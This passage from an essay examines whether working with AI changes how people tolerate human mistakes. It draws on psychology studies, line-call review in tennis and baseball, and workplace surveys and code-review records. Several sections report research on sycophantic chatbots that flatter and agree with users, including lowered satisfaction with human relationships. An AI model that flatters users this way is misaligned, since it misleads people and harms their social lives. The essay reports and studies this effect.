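In *AI induced dehumanization* (2025), Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill argue that when an AI has social and emotional skills, people see it as having a humanlike mind, though a lesser one than a person's. They then rate real people's minds closer to that lower level. Kim and McGill call this assimilation, and found that it led participants to accept or take part in various kinds of mistreatment of employees.

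The paper's *Methodological Details Appendix* describes follow-up studies. In one, participants came to see people as more like machines, but not more like animals. In another, participants gave less to charity after encountering AI agents that looked very humanlike than after encountering less humanlike ones. Those who see people as a bit like machines may think less about the tiredness or distraction that usually excuses a mistake. This is a guess, because these studies measured mistreatment and generosity rather than reactions to mistakes.

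The finding most relevant to near-flawless AI is that the dehumanizing effect weakened when the agents had abilities no human could have. People then contrasted the agents with humans instead of assimilating the two. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) accordingly advises companies to emphasize how AI differs from people and to remind customers when they are dealing with a person. A system that checks forty pages in seconds without an error is clearly unlike a human. By this logic, it should harm the editor's view of colleagues less than a chatty assistant that sympathizes about deadlines and makes occasional mistakes. This supports the view that people keep a separate standard for humans, and suggests that the standard is least likely to change when the machine is obviously superhuman.

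### Results that point the other way

In *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024), participants received an unfair share in a division made by either an AI or a person. They later had the chance to punish a different person who had behaved badly. Those whom the AI had treated unfairly were less likely to do so than those whom a person had treated unfairly, which suggests that dealing with AI does not simply make people stricter.

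The effect appeared across four experiments with 2,425 participants. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that people blame an AI less than a person for the same unfair decision and, having let the first offense pass, feel less need to act on the second. In one experiment, where participants' choices had real consequences, the effect held even though the unfair decision and the later encounter took place in different contexts.

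Less punishment isn't quite the same as more tolerance. The wrongdoers in the experiments had been unfair, not just careless like the editor's colleague. The researchers also call the reaction indifference, and count punishing wrongdoers as a way of helping others. Harrell and Traeger point out that the experiments included no fair or neutral AI, so the results can't show whether people react the same way after dealing with a machine that behaves well.

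Still, the result doesn't fit well with a general rise in standards. It fits better with the idea that time with AI leaves people slightly less concerned about one another, while their standards for good work may not have changed. Someone less concerned about others might praise Taylor's joke less, because being generous about a stranger's work is a small kindness. The same person might also defect more in a game and be less likely to punish a stranger's bad behavior. Harrell and Traeger measured lower empathy, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation across all these tasks.

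Other experiments found no spillover. *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (King's College London, 2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers online and had either an algorithm or a human manager assign their tasks. Some workers got the better-paid task they wanted and others didn't. Those with the algorithmic boss were less satisfied and performed worse. In a separate survey several days later, however, they were as willing as the others to let AI replace officials in areas such as policing and welfare, whether or not the algorithm had given them the better-paid task.

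Reading about AI did change the workers' views. During the task, some read expert comments about its benefits, such as greater accuracy and consistency, and others read about risks such as racial bias. Days later, the first group was more supportive of using AI in government and the second was less supportive, even among people who had started out with the opposite opinion. Margalit and Raviv asked about public policy, so we can't infer from their findings how workers would treat a colleague who made a mistake. But the findings do suggest that people's own experience with a machine doesn't change their broader opinions unless somebody connects the two for them. For example, an editor might read error-free AI drafts for months and draw no conclusion about colleagues until a manager circulates a chart of error rates.

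AI may also change which human qualities people care about. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens' Expectations* reports survey experiments that asked members of the Norwegian Citizen Panel what they wanted from officials who deal with the public. When the officials used AI, people tended to consider their technical expertise less important, and sometimes preferred officials who were more like themselves. The paper concludes that as AI takes over technical judgments, people put more weight on shared experience and empathy. If the same holds in an office, people might become more tolerant of a colleague's arithmetic mistakes and less forgiving of a cold reply to a worried client.

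### The norm leakage hypothesis

In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to unify several of these results under the idea of norm leakage, in which habits people acquire in conversations with AI carry over into how they talk to and judge other people. Psychologists have long known that people bring social manners such as politeness to their dealings with computers, and norm leakage would run in the opposite direction.

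In the proposed process, a user finds that a curt command gets as good an answer as a courteous request, and that the AI never takes offense or asks for an apology. The user gets into the habit of giving curt commands and carries it over to colleagues, whose objections and delays start to seem unreasonable. Gu and colleagues think that chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to flatter and agree, makes this worse. They cite work in which eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and in which a single flattering exchange made users less willing to repair a quarrel.

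The article offers a hypothesis and presents no new data. Most of its evidence comes from brief experiments, which can show that using an AI for a few minutes has an effect right afterward, but not that a habit has formed. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also mention a four-week study in which heavier chatbot users socialized less with people, but that study can't show that the chatbot was the cause because every participant used one.

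Some of the evidence fits the hypothesis less well than the article implies. Participants in the caption experiments were more demanding with the AI but just as polite, so whatever carried over to Taylor's rating was not rudeness. Gu and colleagues cite Harrell and Traeger on the harm done by bots that defect, but don't mention that cooperative bots made people more cooperative with the next person, which suggests that good habits can carry over too. The article does acknowledge elsewhere that an AI that models patience might have a good influence.

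Newer evidence makes lasting effects more plausible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. One study followed a representative American sample for three weeks. By the end, users of a sycophantic AI were almost as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose between AI styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, though they didn't think its advice was better.

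Three weeks is long enough for expectations to shift, which the caption and cooperation experiments could not show. However, the expectation that shifted was about being understood, and a friend who disagrees with you hasn't made a mistake. The participants' stated reason for their preference also distinguishes agreeableness from accuracy, and an AI can have either without the other. Norm leakage depends on agreeableness, so a strict fact-checking tool that keeps correcting an editor might reduce it, even if the tool almost never errs.

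Gu and colleagues suggest designing AI systems that stay respectful without flattering, set limits when a user becomes demeaning, and make clear when a conversation passes from a machine to a person. These changes would not affect the AI's accuracy. If accurate AI makes human mistakes look worse by comparison, the changes would do little to help a colleague who gets a percentage wrong.

### The experiment that is missing

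None of the spillover experiments described so far varied the AI's accuracy and then measured how people treated a human's mistake. Tey and colleagues varied what people believed about their partner, Bernays and colleagues varied how people spoke to ChatGPT, and Harrell and Traeger varied how cooperative the bot was. The closest comparison is in an older study by Dietvorst and colleagues, where seeing a more accurate model didn't lower people's confidence in a human forecaster, but that model was far from flawless.

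The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Two groups of readers would spend an hour checking ten AI drafts. One group's drafts would contain no errors, while four of the other group's would each contain a wrong figure obvious enough that nearly everyone would spot it. A third group would spend the hour on puzzles, to show whether clean drafts make people harsher or faulty ones make them kinder. All the readers would then assess the same report by a human colleague who had worked without AI.

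The colleague's report should come in two versions, one with two slips and one without. The caption experiments lacked this comparison because everybody rated the same caption with the same missing apostrophe. The first row below shows hypothetical marks for the report from readers who had seen faulty AI drafts. The other rows show two ways clean drafts could change those marks.

| What the clean AI drafts do to readers | Mark for the report without slips | Mark for the report with two slips | Penalty for the slips |
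|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Make them stricter about mistakes | 90 | 74 | 16 |
| Make them less generous in general | 84 | 74 | 10 |

A researcher who used only the flawed report would see the mark fall from 80 to 74 in both the second and third rows, and might conclude that tolerance had dropped in both. It has dropped only in the second row. In the third, readers give everyone lower marks, including colleagues who made no mistakes.

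Readers might also miss the slips, particularly if an hour of clean drafts had led them to skim. After collecting a first mark, the researchers should therefore point out both slips to everyone and ask for a second mark. They should do this themselves, because using software would add the separate effect of a machine catching a person's mistake. They could also test whether the same readers had changed how readily they called something a mistake, or how willing they were to give the colleague another report.

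Half the readers should believe that colleagues wrote the ten drafts. If only those readers then penalize the colleague's slips more heavily, that would suggest a separate standard for humans. An extra group should see an AI checker flag the colleague's slips. If standards rise only where a machine can check the human, that group should penalize the slips more heavily, and the clean drafts should make little difference, whoever readers think wrote them.

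Another useful version of the experiment would give readers AI drafts with errors that almost nobody notices. If those readers judged the colleague as harshly as readers of error-free drafts did, then how accurate the AI seems would matter more than how accurate it is.

The question probably remains unsettled partly because a study would need so many people. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 550 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the caption experiments. Comparing two penalties needs about 2,200, because each penalty is itself a difference between two groups and so has twice the statistical noise. Repeating the comparison with drafts credited to colleagues brings the total to about 4,400, not counting the puzzle group or the extra versions. Harrell and Traeger recruited close to that number, so a well-funded team could do it. The researchers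 should also ask the readers to assess another report a week later, because a grudge that fades within hours would matter much less to the colleague than a lasting change in standards.

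## What happened in tennis and baseball when machines could correct officials

Professional sport has provided something like the missing experiment for twenty years. Since 2006, tennis players at many tournaments have been able to appeal an official's line call to a camera system. In 2026 Major League Baseball (MLB), the top league in North America, began letting players appeal an umpire's calls on pitches in a similar way. In both sports a person makes the call first, and if a player appeals, everyone in the stadium learns within seconds whether it was wrong.

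Calls in sport also have right answers, such as whether a tennis ball landed in or out, while an editor and a colleague can disagree about whether a paragraph is clear. Hawk-Eye, the camera system used in both sports, has an average error in tennis of 3.6 mm according to its makers, about a twentieth of the ball's width. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) follows the men's tour in treating Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth.

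Researchers have mostly studied how officials respond to corrections. There is no good data on how well players, managers and fans tolerate officials' mistakes, only evidence from ejections, one survey and a handful of incidents.

### How tennis officials changed their calls

Up to nine line judges and a chair umpire call a match without seeing Hawk-Eye's reading. A player who disagrees with a call can challenge it, and a large screen then shows where the ball landed. Players get two or three challenges per set and lose one only if it fails.

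Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's singles matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterward. Hawk-Eye was already recording the ball in the earlier matches, so the researchers could count wrong calls the same way in both periods, including those nobody challenged.

Once tennis players could challenge calls, officials became more likely to call close balls in. Before challenges, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, and that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed in by less than 20 mm fell by 4.1 points.

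The likely reason is that a mistaken "in" call is easier to undo. If the screen shows that the ball was out, the challenger normally wins the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped the rally, and nobody can know how it would have ended. The chair umpire has to judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, then either award the point or order a replay, and the players can dispute that judgment.

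Officials' behavior within matches fits this explanation. After a challenge reversed an "out" call, they became more likely to call later close balls in. A reversed "in" call had the opposite effect, but a smaller one. A leading tennis official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

Officials had shifted toward mistaken "in" calls, which players were more likely to expose. Challenges corrected 33.8% of these mistakes but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. Officials therefore seem to have cared more about how awkward a correction would be than about how likely it was.

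In the November 2026 version of their paper, Almog and colleagues report no evidence that tennis officials became less accurate once players could challenge their calls, as they might have if a machine's corrections had made them careless. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the error rate of officials' first calls fell by 1.1 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain. Serves, which average 150 km/h, are a partial exception. On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim, describing the tennis research as showing that review reduced errors on close calls overall.

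Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, so other differences between them could have contributed to the shift toward calling balls "in". When the researchers compared only tournaments observed in both periods, the shift shrank by about 30%, and chance could explain what remained. The evidence from within matches doesn't depend on that comparison, but it can't prove cause and effect either.

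The raw counts also show how many mistakes the sport went on accepting.

| Per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before players could challenge | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With challenges, first call | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With challenges, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Even with Hawk-Eye, a nearly exact machine, available to check calls, 9% of close calls stayed wrong. Players rarely ran out of challenges, so most of these mistakes stood because the player didn't notice them or didn't think them worth a challenge. For the first couple of years, the sport's own assessors didn't use Hawk-Eye's data to evaluate officials either.

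### How baseball's challenge system works

When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it passed through an area above the plate known as the strike zone, and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. The umpire makes these calls on most pitches, and many are very close.

Under the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system, the umpire still makes every call. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call immediately by tapping their head, and everyone in the stadium then sees where the pitch went. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, managers and coaches can't challenge, and each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

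Players made 10,557 challenges in the first full season, or 4.35 per game. Of these, 5,686 (54%) overturned the umpire's call, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers, who have the best view, won 59% of their challenges, while batters won 49% and pitchers 40%.

These figures make umpires look worse than they are, because players pick out the calls they think are wrong. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported in April that players were challenging about one ball or strike call in 39. At a 54% success rate, challenges overturned roughly one call in 72. Over the season, the crowd also saw umpires proved right 4,871 times, almost as often as they were proved wrong. An AI checker that lists only a colleague's mistakes doesn't remind the editor of what the colleague got right.

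The correct call depends more on definition in baseball than in tennis. The official rulebook describes a three-dimensional strike zone whose height depends on the batter's stance. The automated zone is a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and extending from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. A pitch can therefore pass through the rulebook zone at the front of the plate and miss the automated one.

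*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven years MLB spent settling on this arrangement. Earlier versions followed the rulebook more closely but produced calls that players found strange, so the league adjusted the strike zone to match what umpires had been calling. Umpires' habits therefore helped set the standard now used to correct them. The fans interviewed for the paper still praised the system for getting calls "correct".

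### How umpires responded to corrections

Lee and colleagues analyzed 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to 2026 and the 8,447 challenges that players made up to August 24, 2026, of which 53.6% succeeded. They separated changes in where umpires place the edge of the strike zone from changes in how consistently umpires apply that edge.

In 2026 umpires called a smaller strike zone, closer to the automated one, and the change was larger than the trend of earlier years predicted. Their consistency stayed on its existing trend. For the most common type of fastball, umpires called strikes on 25.0% of pitches just outside the automated zone, down from an average of 41.9% in earlier seasons. They still called balls on about 15% of pitches just inside it.

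Umpires may have been avoiding public corrections, or they may have been following the new definition of the zone, which was introduced at the same time. The researchers also judged all twelve seasons by the 2026 zone, which makes earlier umpires look worse, because some 2019 calls they counted as mistakes were ordinary by the standards of that year.

Individual corrections briefly changed how umpires called pitches. After a challenge turned a ball into a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone for the rest of that game, mainly at the edge where the mistake had occurred. After a challenge turned a strike into a ball, the zone seemed to shrink, but chance could explain this. The researchers could detect neither effect by the start of the umpire's next game, though they might have missed a small one. Umpires seem to respond to a public correction by adjusting their zone for the rest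 of the game, without getting better at telling balls from strikes.

Before 2026, umpires tended to call a smaller strike zone for batters with several All-Star selections, which helps the batter. That advantage narrowed in the first season of challenges, and public correction may have contributed to the change.

### Whether players became fussier

The challenge figures offer a rough test of whether players came to expect more of umpires during the season. If getting used to corrections made players less tolerant, they should have objected to closer and closer calls. They would then have made more challenges and lost more of them, because pitches near the edge of the zone are harder to judge.

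Players challenged more calls as the season went on. They averaged 4.05 challenges per game through the first three weeks and 4.28 through late August. The rate for the last five weeks was about 4.6, calculated by subtracting the August totals from the full-season totals. But the success rate barely changed, from 54% in April to about 55% in those final weeks. Players were probably getting better at spotting mistakes rather than objecting to smaller ones, though both could have happened if better judgment kept the success rate steady.

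The challenge rate rose again in the playoffs. Blum (2026), in *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*, counted 4.8 challenges per game in the first two rounds, 59% of them successful. Players may tolerate less error when more is at stake, but teams also keep the challenges they win, so a team that succeeds more often can challenge more often.

The rules discourage fussiness, because a failed challenge uses up one of only two. A baseball player who objects to everything will have no challenges left by the late innings. An editor who points out a colleague's outdated agency name faces no such limit and may never learn that the objection was wrong. The small change in players' behavior may therefore reflect the limit on challenges rather than the players' patience.

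### Whether people argued with umpires less

Baseball umpires can eject a player, coach or manager from a game, most often for arguing. Ejections are the best long-running record of open anger at officials, but they are a poor measure of tolerance for error because they depend on the umpire's patience as well as the complainer's.

MLB recorded 189 ejections in 2024 and 161 in 2025, the two seasons before the challenge system, and about 60% in each year involved balls and strikes (Altoona Mirror, 2026). Grab Some Pine's *Ejections fell in baseball's first challenge season, except in the Giants dugout* (2026) compared 2025 with 2026 using the league's box scores. The site is small and its 2025 total is higher than MLB's, but it counted both seasons the same way.

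| Who ordered the ejection | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-plate umpire | 139 | 60 | −57% |
| Base umpires | 34 | 61 | +79% |
| All umpires | 173 | 121 | −30% |

Ejections were already declining. If the total had fallen by the same proportion as in the year before, it would have reached about 147, so the earlier trend accounts for perhaps half of the drop. It can't account for the much larger fall in ejections by the home plate umpire, who makes the calls that players can now challenge.

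The Close Call Sports (2026) log, which records the cause of each ejection, suggests the same thing. None of the 17 ejections it lists between August 28 and September 25 was over a called ball or strike. Four were over checked swings, where a batter starts to swing and tries to stop. The base umpires often decide whether the batter went too far, and the challenge system doesn't cover those decisions.

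Players may be just as intolerant of a plate umpire's wrong strike call as they were before the machine, but now have a better way to deal with it than shouting, because they can have it reversed in seconds. To measure tolerance, a researcher would have to count arguments per mistake that stood, and compare wrong calls made while a team still had challenges with wrong calls made after it had run out.

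An incident on May 1 shows why the second group matters. The home-plate umpire ejected a Miami Marlins player and the team's manager over a third strike in the ninth inning. Close Call Sports noted that the call was correct, but Miami had already lost both its challenges. If this pattern were common, it would mean that players and managers stay calm with the home-plate umpire only while they can still challenge calls.

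People also began arguing about the challenges themselves. According to Close Call Sports, an umpire ejected the Minnesota Twins' manager in the season's first week in a dispute over the timing of an opponent's challenge, and in August an umpire ejected a Texas Rangers player over a rejected challenge that the player thought had come in time. Its log contains several similar disputes. Umpires no longer have the final say on the pitch, but they still decide who may ask for a review, and some of the anger is now about those decisions.

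The rise in ejections by base umpires is harder to interpret. If standards rise generally, people used to instant correction of strike calls should be less patient with a checked-swing call that no one can correct. The figures fit that prediction, but they also fit two simpler explanations. Managers who would once have been ejected early over a strike call may now stay in the game long enough to argue about something else, and a count as small as 34 ejections can vary widely from year to year.

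The figures least support the idea that people become harsher wherever a machine can show that a human was wrong. Mock jurors blamed a radiologist more when an AI had flagged the missed bleed, but baseball ejections fell exactly where the machine could contradict the official. This may be because a baseball challenge corrects the mistake, whereas the patient in the malpractice story had already been harmed. Whether a machine calms people or angers them may depend on whether it exposes the error in time to fix it.

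### A bad day for one umpire

Corrections can still embarrass an official. On the first Saturday of the 2026 season, players challenged eight of umpire C. B. Bucknor's calls in a game between Cincinnati and Boston, and six of the challenges succeeded. Two successful challenges in a row each cancelled a third strike against the same Cincinnati batter, and the home crowd "roared with delight," Front Office Sports (2026) reported. The crowd also had reason to cheer because both corrections helped its team.

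Alex Cora, Boston's manager, said afterward that Bucknor "has one job to do" and that the system let everybody see how it had gone. Heavy's *MLB ABS System Brings Insights After Opening Weekend* reports that in the same answer Cora also said, "we're all human, it's not easy." He both criticized the umpire's performance severely and excused it, though the criticism alone would suggest that the machine had raised the standard for umpires.

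Cora's two remarks concern different parts of tolerance, namely how people rate a performance and whether they think the person should keep doing the job. The six visible reversals made it easy to rate Bucknor's performance poorly, but Cora stopped short of saying that Bucknor shouldn't umpire. An editor could likewise give a colleague's report a low mark and still assign that colleague the next one.

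The novelty also faded. On the opening weekend, crowds cheered every challenge that went the home team's way, but three weeks into the season CBS Sports described the system as routine. If embarrassment depends partly on the crowd's excitement, it will be greater in the first weeks of any such system than later on.

### What players and fans said they wanted

MLB tested both the challenge system and full automation in its minor leagues before bringing the technology to the major leagues. Under full automation, the machine called every pitch and the umpire heard the result through an earpiece. The league then surveyed players, coaches and fans in 2024, and Wang and colleagues report the results from documents that MLB supplied.

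| Preferred system | Players and coaches | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire calls every pitch, players can challenge | 54% | 47% |
| Umpire calls every pitch, no machine | 38% | 30% |
| Machine calls every pitch | 8% | 23% |

Among players and coaches, 92% wanted a person to make the first call on every pitch, as did 77% of fans. In both groups, an umpire with no machine was more popular than a machine with no human judgment. These figures are among the few direct measures of whether people are willing to keep humans in a job that a machine can do more accurately.

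The survey supports the idea that people keep a separate standard for humans, but less strongly than the totals suggest, because respondents may have been defending the game rather than the umpire. Catchers practice receiving a pitch in a way that makes it look like a strike, a skill that would be worthless if a machine made every call. Wang and colleagues found that preserving this kind of skill was one reason the league chose a challenge system. Someone who wants to keep it in the game needs umpires who can be fooled, but that doesn't mean they forgive umpires' mistakes.

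Players and coaches, whose careers depend on the calls, were the group most keen to keep umpires in charge. This counts against the view that people with the most to lose from human error will be the first to demand a machine. Yet only 38% of them wanted to leave mistakes uncorrected. The largest group in both columns wanted a human to make the calls and a machine to correct the mistakes that players challenged.

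Most respondents also had not seen the system in a major-league game when they took the survey, since MLB first used it in spring training in 2025. Experience with a technology can make people like it more or less. Repeating the survey after a few seasons of challenges would show whether support for full automation grows as people see more than half of challenged calls overturned.

### From correcting officials to replacing them

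The challenge system might protect human officials by correcting their worst mistakes. It might also lead to their replacement, by showing several times a game that the machine is better. Both have happened in sport, and it isn't yet clear which is more typical.

Lee and colleagues note that the Korea Baseball Organization automated ball and strike calls throughout its league in 2024, two years before MLB introduced challenges. Korean umpires no longer judge pitches, so they can't make wrong strike calls, and we can't learn from full automation whether players would have kept tolerating umpires' mistakes.

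Tennis moved more slowly. Wimbledon let players challenge line calls from 2007 and replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025, so human judges worked for 18 years alongside a machine that could correct them. That is a long time if challenges were only a step toward replacing the judges. But challenges did accustom players and crowds to treating the machine's call as final, which made it easier to question the need for a less accurate human call first. Once a system can call every ball instantly, a tournament can also save money by dropping its line judges, even if nobody has lost patience with them.

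In Wimbledon's first year without line judges, the electronic line-calling system failed to call a ball that Sonay Kartal hit out in a fourth-round match on Centre Court. The chair umpire had the point replayed, and Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, who should have won the point, lost the game. The All England Club, which runs the tournament, said operators had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court. It called this human error and then removed the operators' ability to switch the tracking off manually.

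The explanation seems to have been accurate, and it also left the machine's reputation intact, because it attributed the failure to a person and implied that the cameras would have got the call right. Pavlyuchenkova also blamed the chair umpire for not stepping in when the system made no call. This comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the remaining humans take the blame when an automated system breaks down. The club responded by giving people less control, so operators can no longer switch the system off, even when it malfunctions.

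Since early May 2026, one of baseball's top minor leagues has let players challenge checked-swing calls, using cameras that track the bat. The rulebook never defined a swing in measurable terms, so the trial uses a new rule that the batter has swung if the head of the bat passes 45 degrees beyond the handle. If MLB adopts the system, machine review would extend from calls made behind the plate to calls made by the base umpires. Umpires would keep their jobs, but people would have to accept even fewer of their calls without challenge.

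The record so far suggests that a public but limited right to correct officials can coexist with human judgment for many years. In baseball's first season with this right, there was less open anger over the calls it covered. It is not known whether the right made anyone more tolerant of the mistakes that remained. Tennis still eventually removed the officials whose calls were being corrected.

### How far this carries beyond sport

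Sport is most like the editor's office when it is clear what the right answer was and someone can still fix the mistake. If a checker catches the colleague's wrong percentage before the report goes out, the editor can correct it in a minute, and the colleague may face less criticism. A wrong percentage that a client finds after acting on the report is more like the missed bleed.

The comparison with tennis and baseball is weaker for work that people can't measure. An AI system that grades essays or reviews legal arguments has nothing like a ball's position to check against, so a person who disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. A workplace that counts every such disagreement as a human mistake will greatly overestimate how many mistakes its staff make.

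Offices also tend to lack the features that make a challenge bearable in baseball. A player has to risk something to question the umpire, the umpire is often right, and everyone sees when he is. A manager could copy this by limiting how often staff may send a colleague's work for automated review and by reporting the work that passes as well as the work that fails. None of these studies tested this in an office.

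The tennis finding most likely to apply elsewhere may be about which mistakes people choose to risk. In every 100 close calls, officials under review left about 0.4 more mistaken "in" calls and about 1.6 fewer mistaken "out" calls uncorrected than officials who had kept their old habits. Almog and colleagues calculate that this change reduces total harm if the two mistakes are equally harmful, but increases it if a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much damage as a mistaken "out" call.

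In tennis, a point is at stake whichever way an official errs. The stakes would be different in an office that decides disability claims and has an AI review every decision. Correcting a wrongful refusal would mean sending a late payment, but correcting a wrongful approval would mean asking a sick person to give money back. Staff who dread doing that might begin to refuse doubtful claims. Even if they made no more mistakes than before, more of the mistakes would fall on people who needed the money, and a manager who watched only the error rate would not notice.

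## Whether workplaces allow fewer mistakes once AI is in use

Few offices record how many mistakes managers let pass, so the argument about AI at work rests heavily on surveys and opinion. Commentators often say that AI is "raising the bar" for workers. This describes a loss of tolerance for human error only if it means that managers accept fewer mistakes, but it may also mean that they expect more work or expect it sooner.

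### Where the claim comes from

Svetlana Makarova, who works on AI products at the healthcare company IKS Health, argues most directly that AI reduces tolerance for mistakes. "Customer expectations recalibrate to AI's consistency," Makarova told Business Insider in an interview that technewsforg33ks reposted as *AI doesn't get stressed, tired, or have a bad day at work*. Makarova calls the result a "humanity discount", in which ordinary human variability starts to count against people. Makarova thinks standards rise generally, but gives no data on what customers complain about or forgive.

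The idea is older than today's AI systems. In 2023, when chatbots still made frequent, obvious mistakes, BusinessLIVE's *It is better to embrace human traits than try compete with robots* argued that trying to imitate machines had made workplaces "less patient, less civil".

Other commentators mostly discuss expectations about volume and speed. *How AI turned your best work into the bare minimum* (Schawbel, 2026) describes three-week projects that now take one week, after which the employer fills the time saved with more assignments. It reports that 54% of managers say AI has directly increased workplace expectations, but does not specify which expectations. It also cites a survey of 2,500 employees and IT decision-makers by Schawbel's research firm and the software company GoTo, in which 43% of employees said they had used AI-generated content that they suspected was poor or contained errors.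 Employees would be less likely to take that risk if their managers punished every mistake.

BCG's *AI at Work* (2026) comes closest to measuring rising standards. BCG, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed 11,749 office workers, managers and leaders. Asked how AI had changed their work, 60% agreed that the bar for what is considered "good enough" is higher, and 17% disagreed. But work can fall short of "good enough" because it is shallow, plain or late, as well as because it contains errors.

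Another possible reason for the higher bar is that AI has changed which tasks people do. In the same survey, two-thirds of respondents said AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with complex, high-stakes work. Suppose a manager has always accepted slips in meeting notes but never in contracts. If AI now writes the notes, the staff spend all day on contracts and feel that nobody forgives mistakes anymore, even though the manager's standards haven't changed.

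### More work, and more chances to make mistakes

There is much better evidence that employers expect more output than that they allow fewer mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations*, published by In Business Phoenix, describes a February 2026 survey of 1,250 full-time American office workers. In it, 21% said their employer required them to use AI, and another 39% said their employer expected it. Nearly half said leaders mention AI when assigning additional responsibilities, according to Allwork.Space.

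*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed record, covering 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it into the product.

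The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers found strong evidence that developers' own use of AI raised output. Their main estimate is an increase of about half, but they are less sure of the size than of the direction. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI.

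The share of changes that the company later reverted, or undid, did not rise. A revert is a rough sign of a serious mistake, since someone has to notice the problem and decide to undo the change. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it can't show how strict people were about mistakes. Developers might have made mistakes at the same rate as before and met the same reaction, or they might have made more mistakes that colleagues missed or fixed in other ways.

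An output target could also reduce tolerance without anyone intending it. He and colleagues estimate that each developer's pull requests rose to 1.8 times their earlier level, while reverts rose to only 1.4 times. At those rates, a developer who used to make 100 changes and have five undone would now make 180 and have seven undone. The share undone would fall from 5% to 3.9%, but a manager who counts mistakes per person would see two more than before. If that manager still allows only five, the developer has to be more accurate than ever to stay within the limit.

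### Faster work

A tighter deadline can have a similar effect. A manager who gives an analyst one week instead of three, but accepts no more errors than before, has made the same standard of accuracy harder to meet. The experiments in which dealing with AI made delays feel longer suggest that people could also become less patient, though none of them tested patience between colleagues.

Schawbel argues that speed is taken as a sign of performance because it is easy to see, while the work of catching AI's errors goes unnoticed. This is plausible, but the article does not compare how managers rated fast and careful employees. At the company that He and colleagues studied, writing code faster did not always get it approved sooner. Changes labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting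 for size.

### What code reviewers let pass

Code review is the closest thing an office has to a record of how well it tolerates mistakes, because reviewers leave written comments on colleagues' work. If AI made reviewers less tolerant, they should comment more and approve less readily.

At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that any human reviewed at all fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. This was probably due to workload rather than a decision to be kinder, since the number of pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

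The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. This might mean that reviewers became stricter and rejected more work, but it might also mean that developers with an AI assistant started more changes that they later abandoned.

Reviewers across the industry are also writing fewer comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzes code projects from 224 organizations, including many prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no trace of AI. Humans still reviewed about 80% of those apparently unaided changes, as they had before, so a drop in reviews doesn't explain the drop in comments on them.

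This is one of the few before-and-after records of how people respond to colleagues' work, and it is evidence against the prediction that AI makes them fussier. But it doesn't show that they have become more forgiving. Developers may have used AI to clean up their code before review, leaving less to criticize. Automated reviewers may have already raised the obvious problems. Or human reviewers may be missing mistakes rather than accepting them, because they are too busy to look closely.

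Reviewers seem to want something more from authors who use AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common. Most also said that their expectations about communication had changed. There were only five written comments, but they suggest that this happened mainly when a submission came without context or merely repeated what a tool had produced. These reviewers wanted an author who could explain the change and answer for it, so even an error-free submission could fall short.

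### How much accuracy people want at work

In *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*, Besanson and Todeschini (2026) asked people in four English-speaking countries how important it was that their AI tools gave accurate output at work and in their personal lives. The 170 who answered for both were much stricter about work.

| How important accuracy is | AI tools at work | AI tools in private life |
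|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 24.1% | 8.8% |
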